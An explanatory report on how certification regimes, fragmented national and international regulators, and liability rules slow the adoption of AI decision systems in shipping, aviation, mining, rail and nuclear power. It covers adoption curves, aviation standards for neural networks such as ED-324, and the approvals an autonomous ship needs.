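# How regulatory fragmentation and liability slow AI adoption in heavy industries

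## Adoption lags and the bodies that approve new machines

An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming technically usable and its use by a stated share of an industry, normally half. Shipping, aviation, rail, mining and nuclear power tend to have long lags. These lags have become a pressing issue because the industries now have to decide what to do with AI decision systems, which use learned components to recommend or make operational decisions such as steering, routing, inspection or shutdown.

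The five industries share traits that have little to do with AI. Their equipment lasts for decades. The first aircraft to use Garmin's automatic landing system in a real emergency dates from 1984 and got the system only in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. Accidents in these industries are rare but severe, so an operator can't release a flawed version, watch it fail and patch it. One disaster can also set back a whole industry. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) quotes a saying among nuclear engineers: "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". Partly for that reason, the law requires approval before use, while much of the economy relies on complaints and lawsuits afterwards. Medicine also has severe failures and prior approval, but a diagnostic program can be adopted without waiting for long-lived equipment to wear out.

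The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that safety rules slow AI adoption, and that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences. Most of its evidence comes from software that makes predictions about people, such as their criminal or insurance risk, where decades-old statistical methods still dominate. This evidence applies to ships and reactors only by analogy.

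### Three stages, which overlap

The lag has three stages. First, someone writes a rule or technical standard that defines what is safe enough. Then an authority approves a first product. Finally, the product spreads through an existing fleet.

The Japanese container ship Genbu is an example of all three, and The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) gives the dates. The foundation funds a programme of autonomous ships, which held its first demonstrations from January to March 2022, including one that covered about 750 kilometres over more than 18 hours. Japan's transport ministry set up a committee on safety standards and inspection methods in June 2024, which published its findings in June 2025. After testing, the ship received a certificate from ClassNK, a private inspection body, on 26 January 2026, passed the ministry's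 inspection on 28 January and entered regular service on 30 January. The foundation wants autonomous navigation to account for half of Japan's domestic shipping by 2040. If that happens, the lag from the 2022 demonstrations will be about 18 years, about 14 of them after the first approval. The 2040 date is a sponsor's goal, so the actual lag is more likely to be longer than shorter.

The stages are usually less orderly than they were for Genbu. Rio Tinto began introducing autonomous equipment at its iron ore mines in Western Australia in the late 2000s, and the use of such machines spread before the state's mining regulator issued a code of practice for them in 2015. HiNAS Control, a system made by the Korean company Avikus, detects nearby ships and steers to avoid them. Avikus's parent, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai, has fitted the system as standard since 2023, and orders had passed 500 by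 the time the Norwegian inspection body DNV granted it type approval in 2026. Type approval lets the same product go onto many ships without fresh verification each time.

Regulators can also grant the first approval in stages. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes three ships that now sail without a chief engineer aboard because one engineer ashore oversees all three. The next step is permission to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. The electric ship Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, still carries two people while it awaits final approval.

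Because the three stages overlap, adding up their lengths overstates the lag, and speeding up one of them may not shorten it at all. Cutting a year from rule-writing shortens the lag by a year only if everything else was waiting for the rule.

The start and end of the lag also need careful definition. "Technically usable" could mean a successful demonstration or a product that someone can buy, and for Genbu these are four years apart. "Use" is also ambiguous. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Similarly, 500 orders for HiNAS Control don't mean that officers on 500 ships let the system steer.

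### The shape of the spread

The standard description of the third stage comes from corn. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of hybrid seed across the United States, as Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up until about the midpoint, and slows again as it nears its final level. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

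F(t) is the share of the industry using the technology in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint t0 is the year adoption reaches half of K, and k sets how steep the curve is.

If p = F/K is the fraction of the ceiling reached, solving for time gives t = t0 + (1/k) ln(p/(1 - p)). The logarithm is ln 9 at p = 0.9 and minus ln 9 at p = 0.1, so the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k years. The appendix of *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) gives the corresponding formula for any two levels.

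If k is 0.25 per year and the whole industry eventually adopts, going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 17.6 years. A fleet that reached 10% at the start of 2030 would reach 50% late in 2038 and 90% in 2047.

Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that share only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains that the South lagged partly because breeders had to develop suitable seed separately for each locality and went first where the market was largest. Once farmers had the seed, how fast they switched depended largely on the profit from switching. An approval that a manufacturer must win again in each country has much the same effect as the wait for local seed. It delays the start of adoption in each country, even if adoption then rises just as quickly.

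He also found that adoption levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% of acreage in parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, because hybrid seed was not profitable on poor, dry land. If adoption levels off below half of an industry, the adoption lag as defined above never ends. This could happen in shipping, since some ships may never be worth automating.

Fitting the curve early in a technology's spread is risky because, according to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), the estimated steepness, k, is unreliable when the data cover only part of the process. For example, the trade outlet Mining Technology put the number of driverless mining trucks worldwide at 2,080 in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later, and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. A curve with a ceiling of 5,000 and a k of about 1.5 fits both counts exactly, but so does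 one with a ceiling of 100,000 and a k of about 0.63. Adoption is mostly complete on the first curve and has barely started on the second, and the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is less than three years on the first and seven on the second.

### How much the machine may decide

How hard a system is to approve depends heavily on how much it is allowed to do on its own. An advisory system makes recommendations, and a person decides. A supervised system acts, but a person can step in. An unattended system acts with no one monitoring it in real time. These levels apply to both conventional automation and learned systems.

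Decision-support tools are already standard across the world fleet, and the crew on the bridge remains in control, according to Crossley (2026) in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a notice from the ship insurer West.

In December 2025, a 1984 King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Garmin's Autoland took over and landed it near Denver. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, reported that this was the system's first use in an emergency. According to the aviation magazine FLYING, the two pilots were conscious throughout and chose to monitor the system rather than switch it off.

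Mining is the best example of unattended operation. Rio Tinto runs more than 360 driverless trucks in Western Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, with roughly one controller for every 25 trucks, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Nobody overseeing 25 trucks follows the driving of each one, so the individual truck is in effect unattended. Under a stricter definition, the operation as a whole could count as supervised, since controllers watch the fleet and every vehicle on site carries an emergency button that can stop the system.

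So the level describes the operation more than the product. Garmin designed Autoland to fly and land an aircraft without human help, and needed approval for that harder case even though two pilots were watching on the day.

Official scales divide autonomy differently. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has used four degrees, from crewed ships with automated support, through remote control with and without seafarers aboard, to fully autonomous ships. This scale mixes where people are with who or what makes the decisions. An uncrewed ship that a person steers from shore is at the third degree, though its software may have no authority to make decisions. Crossley notes that the IMO drew up the degrees to review its own treaties, and that shipowners now struggle to state the degree of an ordinary ship on forms. The European aviation regulator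 has its own levels for AI.

### Who approves what

The international bodies write common rules. Certification, an authority's formal finding that a design or operation meets the safety rules, happens lower down.

| Industry | International body | Who gives approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | The flag state, often through a classification society |
| Aircraft | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | National or regional authorities, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) |
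| Rail | None with worldwide authority | National regulators, such as the US Federal Railroad Administration; in the EU, also the EU Agency for Railways |
| Nuclear | International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes safety standards | National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Mining | None with worldwide authority | National or state regulators |

A ship's flag state, the country where its owner has registered it, certifies the ship and enforces the rules on it wherever it trades. Classification societies are private bodies that set technical rules for ships and survey them, often on a flag state's behalf; ClassNK and DNV are two of the largest. The Nippon Foundation describes classification as a de facto requirement for hull insurance and bank finance. Both kinds of body may judge the same product. In 2023 DNV verified the design of HiNAS Control, and Liberia's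 ship registry then gave its own approval in principle. The IMO does not approve individual ships. Its voluntary code for autonomous ships took effect in July 2026, and a binding version is scheduled for 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

Aviation has the same two layers but fewer organizations. ICAO, also a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards that member countries write into their own law. The FAA and EASA certify designs, and an aircraft maker with a certificate from one agency still needs the other's acceptance to sell in the other's territory.

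Mining regulators are more local, and their rules can be looser. Western Australia requires a mine operator to submit a project management plan, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, describes what that plan should achieve for driverless machines. An operator may follow another method if it is at least as safe. Regulators call such a code a means of compliance, a method the authority accepts as proof that the operator has met the rule. The code covers trucks, loaders, drills and dozers, but leaves out trains and remote control rooms, which Rio Tinto also uses to run its mines.

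Verma and Williams list slow regulation among the barriers to AI in nuclear power, but they also find AI moving rapidly into reactor design, materials research and maintenance planning with little governance. Both can be true because approval is a much greater burden for systems that affect plant operation than for engineers' desk work.

When several bodies hold authority over one product or operation and their rules or approvals do not line up, the result is regulatory fragmentation.

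### Who answers for an accident

Approval determines whether a machine may operate, but it doesn't determine who pays when the machine causes harm. Under negligence, the injured party must prove that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, the injured party needs to prove only the harm and its cause, however careful the defendant was.

Safety rules and negligence law affect each other. The Western Australian code is admissible in court, and judges may use it to decide what precautions were reasonably practicable. After an accident, an operator without such a code has to argue that question from scratch. This uncertainty may itself deter adoption. One interviewee in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) described adopting AI tools as something a professional does "at your own peril". The interviewees included people from medicine and law,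 so the remark is only suggestive for shipowners, who routinely carry liability insurance.

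## Certification: how aviation tests a learned system

Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s by following radio beams sent from the runway. Many runways have no beam precise enough for this, but a camera and a trained neural network could find those runways as a pilot does. Aviation authorities have decades of experience approving automatic landings, so any difficulty they have approving the camera version comes from the neural network.

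### How conventional flight software wins approval

Approval starts with a list of what could go wrong. Engineers go through the aircraft's functions one by one and ask how bad the result would be if each failed or misbehaved, a step they call functional hazard assessment. The worse the result, the rarer it has to be. For large aircraft, US and European authorities use roughly this scale:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
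|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: heavy extra workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slight extra workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |

At one in a billion, a single aircraft would fly without a break for about 114,000 years, on average, before the failure happened.

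Probabilities like these suit hardware. Pumps and sensors wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and redundancy makes a complete failure much less likely. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out. A program either contains a mistake or it doesn't, and a backup computer running the same program has the same mistake. So authorities ask manufacturers to write and check their code with a level of rigour, from A down to D, that depends on the hazard, rather than to prove a failure probability for it.

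DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, sets out that work. It has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. The FAA and EASA both accept it as a means of compliance.

Most of the objectives serve to link hazards to code in both directions. Suppose the hazard assessment for a radio-beam landing system finds that a faulty receiver could fly the aircraft into the ground. The engineers write a system requirement to alert the crew and disconnect if the receivers disagree by more than a set amount. They derive software requirements from it and break these down until each is detailed enough to code from. Reviewers check that every piece of code traces back to a requirement and that every requirement has a test.

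The team then checks the tests by running them all and recording which code never executed. At level C, every statement has to run at least once. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code performs a function that nobody asked for. Certifiers worry most about the last case, because someone writing tests from the requirements would never look for it.

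### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The first steps are straightforward for the runway camera. Its engineers can write a system requirement such as "report the position of the runway's corners to within a stated error, from three nautical miles out, in daylight". Breaking that requirement down is harder, because nobody writes detailed requirements for the inside of a neural network. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs match a collection of labelled photographs, and no single weight corresponds to a task such as finding the painted threshold or ignoring a nearby motorway.

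In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how neural networks undermine the usual certification evidence. Reviewers can't trace requirements to weights because people can't interpret the weights. The coverage check also stops working because every input passes through the whole network. A single photograph can produce 100% coverage, from which engineers learn nothing about unwanted behaviour.

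In effect, the photographs serve as the detailed requirements. If the training set has almost no snow-covered runways, the network has no requirement for snow, and inspecting the code will not reveal the omission. EASA reached the same conclusion early on. Aviation Today (2021) quoted its view that assurance should shift to the learning process and to whether the data are correct, complete and representative. In EASA's view, the hardest part was guaranteeing that performance on sampled data would carry over to new data.

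Engineers train the network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small flight computer. The conversion can change its outputs slightly, which adds a further risk.

### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

For the worst hazards, flight testing alone cannot replace the certification chain, because showing that a learned system is safe enough would take too many flight hours.

Suppose dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(-λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that probability to 0.05 and solve:

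λ = -ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A target of one failure in a billion hours therefore needs about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would take 342 years. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining produces a different network, so strictly the count starts again. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 about ordinary life-critical software. Ordinary software could get around the problem because the chain from requirement to code provided confidence that testing could not, but a trained network lacks that chain and has to rely on testing.

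Counting images instead of hours doesn't help much. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independently chosen photographs, its true error rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a network processing 20 pictures a second would give a wrong answer about every 4.6 hours. One wrong answer rarely matters, because the software can average over many pictures. But errors cluster, so if low sun on wet asphalt causes one error, it will probably cause errors throughout the approach.

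Simulators can run billions of hours, but the 3/n formula assumes that test conditions come from the same mix as real flights. Simulated hours therefore count only to the extent that the simulated images resemble real ones, and showing that they do requires real flights.

Mathematical proof would avoid sampling. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) describe how researchers proved safety properties of small collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each. The proof problem is NP-complete, so computing time can grow very quickly with network size, and Levy and Perl put the limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons. They prefer a statistical tool called RoMA, which randomly disturbs an input many times and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate the chance of an error. On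 networks small enough for an exact count, RoMA came within 1% of the true figure in under 16 minutes, while exact methods took hours.

That is a real gain for moderate targets. But for a target of one in a billion, the method relies on the far tail of a fitted curve, where there are almost no samples to check it. Levy and Perl name the normal distribution as the method's main limitation.

The remaining option is to put a simpler system around the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes this approach, called run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned component and a fallback takes over when the component leaves safe limits. For the runway camera, the monitor might compare the network's answer with satellite navigation and trigger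 a go-around if the two disagree. The protection is only as good as the monitor. If an independent check is easy to build, the network may not be adding much. The network adds the most in places such as a poorly equipped airfield with jammed satellite signals, where there may be little to check it against.

### A new standard, still in draft

Much of aviation's safety evidence rests on standards that industry committees write and authorities then accept. In 2019 the US-based SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, to write a standard for machine learning. In April 2021 it published a statement of concerns explaining why existing standards fall short. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), a 25-page taxonomy published that December, defines terms and comes with a notice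 that it offers no guidance or objectives. Five and a half years after the committee was formed, it had still not published requirements that a company with a working machine learning system could comply with.

The document meant to change that is ED-324, which SAE numbers ARP6983. It keeps the existing standards for the aircraft, the software and the hardware, and inserts a layer for the learned part between them. Applied to the runway camera, the added work runs roughly like this:

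1. Write requirements for the learned component, including the conditions it must handle, such as distance, weather, light and type of runway.
2. Write requirements for the data, collect them, and show that they cover those conditions. Keep training, validation and test images apart.
3. Train the network, then verify the data and the trained model against their requirements.
4. Build the network into the flight computer under the ordinary standards, and show that it still performs as the trained version did.

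The committee calls the resulting confidence learning assurance. The process restores the traced chain, with the dataset replacing the detailed requirements. It doesn't restore the old check for functions that nobody asked for. Engineers can show that they looked for unwanted behaviour, but they can't identify an unexplained line of code and delete it.

The first edition therefore covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. It excludes information security and human factors. It also stops at level C, so an applicant can't use it if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. A camera that draws a box around the runway for a pilot who is already looking out of the window might qualify, but one that lands the aircraft would not, because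 a failure there could be catastrophic.

The ceiling is close to the level at which testing becomes practical. The target for a level C hazard is one failure in 100,000 hours. Under the 3/n formula, demonstrating that takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would log in 300 days. Level B would take 30 million hours. The committee attributes the ceiling to the novelty of the technology, but the hours needed at level B suggest that raising it will take more than familiarity.

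The standard, ED-324, is not out yet, and its target date has slipped repeatedly. An older copy of the working group's page at EUROCAE gave the end of 2025. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. The notices alongside Taylor (2026) in *NEWSblog September 2026* include consultations on several other drafts but no publication of ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Papers on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow by mid-2027.

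The way standards are written causes part of the delay. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, brought in about 1,800 comments, and the committee has to work through them before the next vote. EUROCAE has 12 staff and almost 150 standards in development, so experts from member organisations do most of the drafting. Standards on subjects other than machine learning also move slowly. A group formed in 2024 to revise the standard for airborne electronic hardware, first published in 2000, expects to finish in 2028, even though nobody disputes the standard's principles.

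### Europe writes the framework first

EASA set up an AI task force in 2018 and published its first roadmap in 2020. It sorts systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) described the levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

| EASA level | What the system does | Nearest equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Below advisory |
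| 1 | Helps a person take in information or decide | Advisory |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Supervised |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Mostly unattended |

The AI levels and the software levels measure different things. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if pilots have no other way to spot its errors.

EASA develops its expectations in concept papers, which are not binding but tell applicants what evidence the agency will want. The first, in 2021, covered Level 1, and the second, in March 2024, added Level 2. EASA asks applicants to define performance measures, test on independent data and quantify how far performance could drop on unseen inputs. The last of these is hard enough that EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to do it. Developers must also be able to explain the system to auditors,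 and pilots must get explanations they can use in the cockpit.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, the last under the current roadmap, and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that the original roadmap scheduled Level 3 guidance for 2028, so the exploratory work is ahead of that schedule.

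Binding rules are further behind. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU AI Act, the EU's general AI law, and contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal is supposed to carry these into the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as its date. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but as of 10 September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The general specifications are of little use to an aircraft maker until the second proposal becomes law.

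The proposal and the standard also depend on each other. NPA 2025-07 refers to the ED-324 draft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard would arrive too late to support the rulemaking.

Companies don't have to wait for either, because EASA can write special conditions for a single project. It says it is already applying its concept papers to certification projects this way. At first, it will not accept learned components at software levels A or B, or any that keep learning in service, nor will it give a network a less demanding level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

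### The FAA starts from single products

The FAA began later, with technical meetings in 2022 and 2023 and a roadmap in 2024. It keeps the existing rules and uses issue papers for whatever they don't cover. In an issue paper, the agency and one applicant settle how that applicant will show compliance. The roadmap separates learned systems, whose weights are frozen, from learning systems, which keep changing in operation, and starts with the frozen ones in low-risk uses.

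Collins Aerospace went through the process with software that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots. Collins replaced the existing method of computing the best altitude, which takes a lot of processing, with a compact neural network. Pilots can ignore the suggestion, so the function is classified as level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, an account of the training data, and test results. The two sides then agreed on what would count as proof, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The software's small size did not reduce the requirements.

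The project shows that current law can accommodate a neural network, but it was about as easy as such a case could be. The older algorithm provides correct answers to compare against, the inputs are a handful of numbers instead of images, and a mistake only wastes some fuel. Cofer, one of the three people who describe the project, works for Collins.

The two authorities disagree about what evidence applicants should provide, and the dispute centers on ED-324. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on the development process and contains too little about the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the installed system meets them. For the runway camera, the applicant would have to state how far the reported corners may be from the real ones,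 and how far they move when the lens is dirty.

Outsiders can interpret measurements of the finished product, but n tests without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Serious hazards therefore require impractically many tests. Process evidence avoids this limit but gives no failure rate, so the authority has to judge how much assurance a well-managed dataset provides. Conventional software had the same problem until decades of service experience resolved it, but learned systems do not yet have such a record.

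Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the authorities don't converge, duplicate certification would probably make learned systems too expensive to field. Their employers, Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, would pay for the duplication, but the concern is plausible because an applicant could end up assembling one body of evidence about its process for EASA and another about its product for the FAA.

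### Crew rules as a second gate

Even if a Level 3 cockpit system were certified, an airline couldn't remove a pilot, because separate operating rules require at least two on large passenger flights. Much of the financial case for advanced cockpit automation depends on changing that requirement.

Manufacturers asked for a smaller step first, with one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both this and flights with a single pilot throughout. For the study, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations*, the researchers examined what the second pilot contributes to safety and which cockpit technologies might replace that contribution, and used simulator trials to see how pilots coped. They reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate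 that having one pilot at the controls is as safe as having two.

Most of the problems involved human factors. A lone pilot may fall ill or fall asleep with nobody there to notice, and has no colleague to catch a wrong entry. A lone pilot also needs a plan for toilet breaks. A resting pilot who wakes to an emergency needs time to become fully alert.

The burden of proof lay with the proposal, which did not meet it with today's equipment. That is a narrower finding than that flying with one pilot is unsafe. A cockpit that could reliably detect an unconscious pilot and land the aircraft would change the comparison, but EASA and ED-324 exclude such a system for now because its failure could be catastrophic. The crew rule is unlikely to change until the system exists, and airlines have less reason to pay for it while the rule stands.

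### What the 737 MAX did to trust

Levy and Perl repeat the claim that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of conventional software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure, since flight control software contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to an approval from 1967. Under the changed product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an old design must meet current requirements for the significant changes, but can often keep the older ones for the rest. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in those conditions, so that the aircraft would feel like earlier 737s and pilots would need little new training.

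MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the third row of the table above, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Boeing later gave the software far more power to move the tail, and the FAA's specialists were not fully informed of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

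The code did what its requirements specified. Engineers could have traced every line to those requirements and still missed the error, which was in the hazard rating that all the later work depended on. Learned systems are open to the same kind of error. ED-324's ceiling at level C may make it more likely, since a company that wants to use the standard has a reason to argue that its system's failure would be no worse than major.

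The accidents also made aviation regulators less willing to rely on each other's work. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's findings on American aircraft. But China grounded the MAX within about a day of the second crash, followed by Europe and then the FAA. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, while EASA carried out its own review and cleared it ten weeks later. Commercial flights in China resumed only in January 2023.

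Since then the FAA and EASA have promised to make full use of their bilateral agreement and cut duplicated work, and Bezzecchi and colleagues want learned systems included. Each authority would then have to accept the other's judgement on a technology for which neither has settled its own method, which is harder after the MAX. EASA is also reviewing the rules that allow old designs. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) adds a task to amend the changed product rule, and another that would require crew alerting systems on already certified large aeroplanes to meet modern standards as far as possible.

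### Is the pace justified?

The best argument for slow certification is aviation's safety record. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every crash also contribute to that record, so nobody can say how much a faster process would reduce safety. But a new system that caused one fatal accident per million flights would cause them at nearly six times the 2024 rate for all causes combined, and a few months of trials would probably not reveal the problem.

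The case against slow approval starts from the accidents that still happen. EASA itself accepts that some AI applications reduce existing risks in ways conventional methods can't. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention helicopters that could spot unexpected obstacles or find casualties in poor visibility, and helicopters fly in far worse conditions than airliners do. Delay does harm there, though hardly anyone counts it, because investigators name an approved system that causes a crash but don't list the approval process as a cause when an unapproved system might have prevented one.

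The delay from being first is easier to measure in medicine. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first product of a new type took about 7.2 months (34%) longer to approve than the products that followed it. Stern estimated that this delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market, and found that small firms were less likely to go first.

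Stern found that pioneers' approval times were largely unrelated to technical novelty and became shorter once the regulator published objective guidelines. If aircraft certification works the same way, ED-324 could speed up approvals even though it makes the networks themselves no easier to understand. The applicant and the authority would no longer have to negotiate from scratch.

Medical devices differ from aircraft in many ways, and Stern measures delay only from the date a company applies. That leaves out the time companies spend waiting for a standard before they apply. In aviation, the standard ED-324 has slipped by a year since mid-2025, which is longer than the whole penalty Stern measured.

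## Fragmented rules: why one ship needs many approvals

An aircraft maker with a machine-learning system mainly has to satisfy the FAA and EASA, and each certificate covers every aircraft of the type. A shipowner needs decisions from more bodies, most of which judge ships one at a time, and nobody rules on one of the most important questions until something has gone wrong.

Suppose a container ship of 5,000 gross tons (a measure of volume) trades between the Netherlands and Britain under the Liberian flag. Its owner installs a navigation system that uses a neural network to recognise other vessels and steer around them. If an officer stays on the bridge, the owner may need little beyond the type approval that products like HiNAS Control already hold. The larger savings come from moving the officer to a control room ashore to supervise several ships at once, which requires everything in this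 table.

| What the owner needs | Who decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the ship and its systems | Classification society | Leaves the ship without class, and so in practice without insurance or a bank loan |
| Safety certificates for the ship and the control room | Flag state, or a society acting for it | Bars the function under that flag |
| Minimum safe manning document | Flag state | Lets the system run but keeps the crew aboard |
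| Passage through territorial waters | Coastal states | Forces a detour, or a crew for that stretch |
| Entry to port | Port states | Ends the voyage |
| A proper lookout under the collision regulations | Inspectors and courts, afterwards | Leads to detention, or to blame for a collision |

### What the flag state asks for

The flag state's certificate matters most, because the other authorities will ask to see it. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets out the procedure for ships that are remotely operated or can carry out some functions without human action. The owner starts with a concept of operations, which describes where the ship will sail, in what weather and traffic, and which tasks people will do and which software will do. The owner then prepares a risk assessment, a list explaining each departure from existing rules,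 and a test plan.

The approval steps may overlap, but parts of the testing have to run in order. The owner needs a provisional certificate before a full-scale trial, and the flag state issues one only after it has approved the test plan and accepted the results for the individual systems. The final certificate has to wait for the full-scale trial because simulation can't replace that trial. An unresolved objection to the test plan therefore delays every later step in this sequence, though discussions about manning or port entry can continue.

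IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) notes that some governments were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The adopted text assigns this to the flag state, which also specifies the test area. But a flag state such as Liberia can't authorize a trial off the Dutch coast by itself, so the owner still needs the coastal state to agree.

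Classification happens alongside flag state certification. Where the flag state delegates its certification to the classification society, the same surveyors can do both jobs, which removes much duplication. A dozen large societies work for many flag states, and their association, IACS, helped to draft the Code.

If Liberia refuses, the owner can register the ship elsewhere and try again. But the certificate lapses when a ship changes flag, and the new flag state must confirm that the ship complies. Owners change flags often, particularly when they sell a ship, so the approval may be worth little to a buyer who uses another registry.

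A control room needs a separate certificate and a separate manning document for each ship it operates. A control room that runs 12 ships under four flags would hold 12 of each, plus a watchkeeping plan that all four flag states have approved. Adding a ship may also reopen the assumptions behind the earlier approvals. The business case for control rooms depends on having one navigator cover many ships, and the Code adds the most work to that arrangement.

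Software updates can trigger another survey if they may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. A developer that wants to retrain its network every month would have to persuade the flag state that most updates don't need one.

### Manning and the lookout

The manning document states how many people a ship needs, what qualifications they must have and, under the Code, which roles someone ashore may fill. A flag state can therefore certify the navigation system and still require the officer to stay on board, which leaves the owner paying for the equipment without saving any wages. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) highlights that if anyone is on board, the master should be too. Removing most of a crew saves less than it seems to, because if even one technician stays, the master should stay as well.

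The lookout is harder to automate. The collision regulations, a 1972 treaty, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate". The international convention on training and watchkeeping lets the officer of the watch be the only lookout in daylight when conditions allow, but requires a second person at night.

A camera arguably satisfies the lookout rule's requirement of "sight", because the rule's stated purpose is a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. An officer ashore with infrared cameras and radar may have a better picture than a tired officer looking through a wet window. The opposing argument is that the drafters meant human senses, and that software classifying pixels does not see in that sense. A navigator who watches the camera feed has a stronger case than an owner who relies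 on the software alone.

The MASS Code allows people ashore to keep the watch, and it lets a flag state treat the control room as part of the bridge under the watchkeeping convention. At the May 2026 session, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience with control rooms to decide this. Under the Code, ships must also comply with the collision regulations as they stand. Because the Code is voluntary, it can't change a treaty, so after a collision in the Thames estuary a British court would interpret the lookout rule for itself, whatever Liberia had accepted as flag state. No authority can give the owner a binding answer in advance on whether a watch kept from shore satisfies that rule.

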